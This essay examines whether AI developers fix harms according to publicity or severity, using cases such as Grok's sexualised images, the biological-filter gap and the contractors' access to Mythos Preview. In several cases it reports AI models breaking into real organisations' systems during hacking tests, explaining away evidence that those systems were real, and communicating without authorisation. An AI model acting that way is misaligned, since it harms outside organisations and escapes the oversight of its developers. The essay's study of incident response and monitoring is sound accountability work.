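Severity depends on the damage done and the number of people affected. Experts could score each harm from 1 to 5 using a written description that leaves out how much coverage the harm got. They would first have to decide whether to score the damage that occurred or the damage that could have occurred. A safety inspector would treat a fire door that doesn't close as more urgent than a cracked window, even though the door hurts nobody until there is a fire.

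Publicity is better measured by counting news articles in a large archive than by counting reports in an incident database. In the AI Incident Database, incidents have between 1 and 58 reports each. *From Incidents to Insights*, by Isabel Richards and her co-authors, does not rely on these counts because a single prolific contributor often supplies most of an incident's reports. One contributor said they stopped looking when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

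An auditor should also count only articles published before the fix, because announcing a fix creates publicity. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) appeared on 31 July, eight days after Anthropic had stopped the tests, so it can't have caused the decision to stop them.

Time to a fix is really two periods added together:

time to a fix = time until the developer discovers the harm + time from discovery to the fix

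Publicity could shorten either the time a company takes to notice a harm or the time it then takes to fix it. If a newspaper reports a fault the company hadn't noticed, the first period gets shorter, but that doesn't mean the company sets its priorities badly. The suspicion that companies respond to publicity rather than severity concerns the second period, when a company knows about several harms and chooses which to fix first.

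When calculating how long a developer takes to fix harms, the auditor should include the harms that are still unfixed. Suppose a developer fixed six harms in 10 days each and has left four others open for a year. If the auditor drops the four open cases, the average time to a fix is 10 days, and the developer looks much faster than it is. The auditor should record those four as "not fixed after 365 days".

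### Public responses to 962 incidents

Richards and her co-authors come closest to testing what makes a company respond. They examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, whose editors have marked official responses from developers and deployers since 2023. The editors had marked 163 reports across 48 incidents. The label was meant for a company openly acknowledging an incident on its own initiative, but only five of the reports fit that description. Many of the others recorded the reactions of victims or legislators, or company comments to journalists, which often blamed somebody else.

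The results suggest that publicity alone often isn't enough to get a problem fixed. Incidents in which one organisation both built and deployed the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with a marked response. In seven of these, the system harmed its users. The company was held to account by legislators or under existing laws in three of the seven, and most of the other responses had little substance. By contrast, Microsoft opened an investigation within a month when the victim was another organisation. The researchers suspect that a victim's power affects the response, which is plausible but rests on very few cases.

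The strongest public reactions often came when nobody knew who had built or used the system. After fake nude images of girls at a New Jersey high school circulated in 2023, parents organised, the police investigated, and state politicians promised a new law. The publicity produced a political response, but no developer had been identified who could fix the system.

The study can't settle the claim, because a company can acknowledge a problem without fixing it. The researchers also didn't score severity or measure how long companies took.

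### What companies changed in their filings

In a larger sample drawn from securities filings, Allmendinger and colleagues found 1,049 cases in which no company involved had named the risk type beforehand. One of the companies named it in the next filing, or reported the incident itself, in only 99 of these cases (9%).

The share was 19% at Microsoft, 12% at Alphabet and 6% at Meta. It also varied by type of harm. Companies caught up on 25% of fraud incidents and 21% of those involving employment, but on only one of 82 discrimination incidents and none of the 127 involving disinformation, surveillance or damage to the shared information environment. The 9% probably overstates how much companies reacted to incidents, because nearly two-thirds of the 99 incidents began in 2023 or 2024, when Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were adding AI risks to their filings anyway.

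The researchers also checked whether companies rewrote warnings they already had. There were 845 incidents in which a company had named the risk both before and after:

| What happened to the warning in the next filing | Incidents |
|---|---|
| No change | 378 (45%) |
| New wording, but nothing new about the risk | 368 (44%) |
| More information about the type of risk | 66 (8%) |
| A reference to the product, technology or harm involved | 23 (3%) |
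| The company reported the incident itself | 10 (1%) |

The 23 specific revisions amount to about 1% of the 1,901 incidents. Tesla made one of them in July 2022, after a fatal crash, and mentioned its Full Self-Driving feature by name.

None of this shows how often companies fixed the underlying problem. A company can fix a fault quickly and rightly leave its warning unchanged because its other products carry the same type of risk, or it can add a carefully worded warning without fixing anything. Allmendinger and colleagues point to several fixes, all of which followed pressure from outside the filings. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its self-driving cars after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

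Two earlier studies offer some evidence that exposure changes behaviour. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and AI companies narrowed gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published those gaps. But in both cases the public got measurements of a known problem rather than a burst of news about a single event.

### Grok's sexualised images

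Grok is the chatbot built into the social network X. In late 2025, reports emerged that people were using it to "undress" photographs of real people, including children, without their consent, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. The research group AI Forensics studied posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. According to Computer Weekly, the group found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those images showed people who presented as women.

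Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. By 15 January, X had told Ofcom that it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026). That was at least 21 days after the images began to spread.

The fix was also incomplete. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cites reports that the changes covered the public Grok account but not the separate Grok assistant on X. On the morning of 15 January, people in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate pictures of real people in swimwear. X also said it would block such images in places where they were illegal, according to The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use*. An auditor who measured the time to X's announcement would therefore record a shorter time than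 one who waited for evidence that the restrictions worked.

Of these cases, this one best supports the claim about publicity. X can't easily say that it hadn't discovered the problem, because its own chatbot was posting the images on its own network. According to The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*, the images had been circulating for weeks before the regulator acted, apparently because Grok had produced pictures of the Princess of Wales in a bikini. If so, a famous victim prompted a response that many unknown victims of the same kind of abuse had not.

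But The Week is interpreting the regulator's motives, not X's. The number of images may also have been growing, and much of the delay fell over Christmas. Ofcom (2026) describes itself as one of the first regulators in the world to act on the reports. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its revenue, so X may have been responding more to the threat of a fine than to the headlines. Publicity could still have mattered indirectly, by getting the regulator's attention.

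### Break-ins during security tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had entered Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of the models' hacking ability. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion and had announced it the week before. OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented and said it was imposing strict controls on its research systems, even though this would slow its work. The incident later led to two of the new tests in GPT-6 Astra's system card.

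The story was international news by the next day (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). Three days after the disclosure, AI executives were publicly demanding more information, and OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026).

OpenAI published that report on 26 August. In a letter to Anthropic the following week, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) highlighted OpenAI's admission in the report that one of its teams had seen the models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody had passed on how significant this was. About eight weeks passed between that sign and the public response.

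Publicity and severity explain this equally well. OpenAI did little about odd communication between models, a warning sign that only its own staff had seen, and a lot about a publicly known break-in at another company. The communication would also have looked much less severe than the break-in.

OpenAI's disclosure also set off a search at Anthropic, which followed this timetable:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
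|---|---|
| January | A Claude model enters outside systems during a test, and nobody notices |
| April | The earliest of three further incidents begins |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face incident |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts searching its records and stops all its hacking tests |
| 24 July | It identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies its testing partner and the three affected organisations |
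| 30 July | It publishes its findings |
| August | It finds the January incident |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In the most serious incident, Claude gained access to several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything. Casar, writing as a critic, argued that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents, and the dates support his argument.

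Anthropic's first search was quick and missed a set of test runs, which the company discovered in August while gathering records for METR. These runs contained the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

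Publicity had a large effect on discovery in this case, but its effect on the decision to stop the tests is less clear. News of OpenAI's failure led Anthropic to look for incidents of its own, and it stopped the tests the day it started looking, when no journalist knew about those incidents. But Anthropic may have expected the news to come out, and it had just seen the reaction to OpenAI.

The investigation also changed how severe the incidents seemed. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because Claude had apparently believed that everything it attacked was part of a simulation. Anthropic later concluded that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless. It now considers the behaviour more severe than anything of the kind in its earlier system cards. This makes it harder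 to compare equally severe harms, because if publicised incidents get months of investigation and obscure ones get none, the obscure ones may look milder only because nobody has examined them.

### How much did Anthropic fix?

Anthropic quickly dealt with the immediate danger. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. The company also built a monitor that stops a test when a model tries to break out, and wrote stricter rules for its testing partners.

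The models' behaviour is harder to fix. In a simulation based on one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. An auditor could record a fix within a day if they counted the open internet connection as the harm, or no fix at all if they counted the model's willingness to attack.

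Anthropic also took some expensive steps before the publicity. In April it stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Around the same time it began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But Anthropic says that in this work it overlooked tests run by outside partners, where the incidents happened.

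Anthropic also gave the recent disclosures about models' behaviour in security tests as its reason for raising its misalignment rating in August. It said that its arguments probably still supported the earlier rating of "very low" and that the change reflected uncertainty. The Next Web reports that senior people inside the company had argued for and against the change.

The old rating depended partly on Anthropic noticing when its models misbehaved, and Anthropic had just learned that it could miss serious misbehaviour for months. thezvi made much the same point about the report's confidence in monitoring. This discovery explains the higher rating better than publicity does, and the rating should probably have gone up even if no newspaper had covered the incidents.

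### Eleven months without biological filters

The August report also disclosed a failure that got far less attention. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they exchanged around 133 million messages with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records that would have alerted reviewers.

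Anthropic later had a Claude model search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the rest, all but 62 were deliberate safety exercises. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. No harm is therefore known, although the model could have missed something. The potential harm was great, because a single success by a terrorist could have killed a great many people.

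The Next Web called this the most serious item in the report, but noted that most coverage led with the misalignment rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) doesn't mention the filters. The summary in OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) concentrates on misalignment, cybersecurity and automated research. (It also says that Anthropic is withholding a new model because of safety concerns. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains experimental models it doesn't intend to release. An auditor who relied on the OECD's automated summary might record a safety response that never happened.)

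Anthropic closed the gap in April, four months before it told the public, so publicity can't have caused the fix. Anthropic didn't know about the gap for most of the eleven months it took to close, so the lack of publicity doesn't explain most of the delay. The Next Web doesn't say when Anthropic discovered the gap, so it's unclear how long the fix took after that.

A second lapse on the same platforms is clearer evidence. In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic that a few contractors were using models they weren't supposed to have. One was Mythos Preview, then among its most capable, which was running without the filters that block biological misuse. The access had lasted several weeks. Anthropic says it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, with no press coverage.

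That is the best counterexample to the idea that companies act only on what is in the news, but it comes from the company's own account. Cutting off someone's access is also easier than retraining a model, which can take weeks. How hard a harm is to fix affects the delay at least as much as publicity or severity might, so a fair comparison has to account for it.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Trigger | Severity | Publicity before the response | Start of harm to first response | Discovery to first response |
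|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's images | Press reports and a regulator | High, with many victims, including children | Very high | At least 21 days | Unclear, but 10 days from the regulator's first contact |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Detection by security staff at both companies | High, one company's systems | Moderate, from Hugging Face's announcement | Unclear | About 8 weeks from the first sign staff saw |
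| Anthropic's test incidents | OpenAI's disclosure | Moderate to high | None about Anthropic, very high about OpenAI | About 3 months for the first three found | Same day |
| Biological filter gap | Not public | No known harm, catastrophic potential | None | 11 months | Unclear |
| Contractors' access to Mythos Preview | Outside tip | No known harm, high potential | None | Several weeks | 90 minutes |

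The severity ratings in the table are rough judgements, and no two cases are similar enough in severity to isolate the effect of publicity. In these cases, most of the delay at Anthropic came before staff discovered the problem. Once they understood what was wrong, they contained it within hours or days, with or without press coverage.

The Grok images and the early sign at OpenAI are different because people at each company either knew about the problem or easily could have. OpenAI's rollback of the flattering GPT-4o update is similar, since testers had doubts before release but the company acted only after users complained. These three cases are the main reason to take seriously the claim that publicity decides what gets fixed. But they are also among the most famous AI failures of 2025 and 2026, so they are bound to make publicity look important.

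### Why publicity and speed could go together anyway

Severe harms often get more publicity, so a developer that responds only to severity can appear to respond to publicity. Suppose a developer fixes every severe harm in 7 days and every mild one in 30, regardless of press coverage. There are 100 harms of each kind, and the press covers 80 of the severe ones and 20 of the mild ones. The publicised harms then take 11.6 days to fix on average and the others take 25.4, although publicity had no effect.

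However, publicity does not closely match severity. A potentially catastrophic failure can get little coverage when there is no victim to interview, as the filter gap did. This mismatch is bad for public debate but useful for research, because researchers can compare severe harms that got little publicity with the famous ones.

A second objection is that publicity reveals harms that developers cannot see. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) argues that news coverage plays a key part in exposing the risks of AI systems. A company has no record of what happens after a user copies a deepfake into a fraudulent advert, so it may have to learn about the fraud from a journalist. A quick fix would then be a sensible response to new information. This defence works well for Anthropic's test incidents but badly for Grok, and it doesn't apply to failures that only the developer is likely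 to spot, such as calculator hacking.

The last objection is the hardest to get around using public records. When a developer fixes a harm that nobody has heard of, it has little reason to announce it. In this invented example, a developer treats publicised and unpublicised harms in exactly the same way:

| Invented example | Publicised harms | Unpublicised harms |
|---|---|---|
| Equally severe harms | 100 | 100 |
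| Fixed within a month | 60 | 60 |
| Fixes the developer announced | 54 | 6 |
| Share that seem fixed within a month | 54% | 6% |

An outsider would conclude that publicity makes a quick fix nine times as likely, when it makes no difference. In reality, the outsider wouldn't have a full list of the unpublicised harms. If only the 40 that the developer was slow to fix came to light, through a lawsuit or a leak, the outsider would see no quick fixes among them.

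Anthropic's 90-minute response would normally have been one of these invisible fixes, and is known only because the company chose to include it in a risk report. Most developers don't publish anything similar, so the public record almost certainly exaggerates the effect of publicity, though nobody can say by how much.

### What data would settle the question

The best source would be developers' internal lists of known problems, including those they fixed quietly. For each problem, an auditor would need to know when the harm began, when the company discovered it, when the first news story appeared, when a working fix was in place, and how difficult the fix was. Severity scores should date from before any publicity, or come from experts who don't know which harms made the news.

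The auditor could then compare harms that are similarly severe and similarly hard to fix. If developers fix 50% of unpublicised harms within a month and 70% of publicised ones, a study would need about 90 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If the difference were 10 percentage points instead of 20, the study would need nearly 400 of each.

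Timing would provide another test. Companies sometimes know about a harm for weeks before it becomes public. If they often do nothing during that time and then fix the harm within days of the first story, publicity is probably responsible. An auditor could also compare harms reported on busy and quiet news days. A story that breaks on election day gets less attention than it would have a week later, for reasons unrelated to the harm's severity. If harms reported on busy news days stay unfixed for longer, severity can't easily explain the delay.

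Companies are unlikely to hand over such lists voluntarily, since plaintiffs' lawyers would want them too. Anthropic says it will set clear criteria for what it publishes about its models' behaviour and when. That would help if the criteria depend on severity and the company follows them even without outside scrutiny. Regulators are better placed to collect the dates. The EU already sets its reporting deadlines by the kind of harm, regardless of publicity, and its AI Office could ask for the dates of discovery and fix in every serious incident report. It could then publish the delays without naming the companies.
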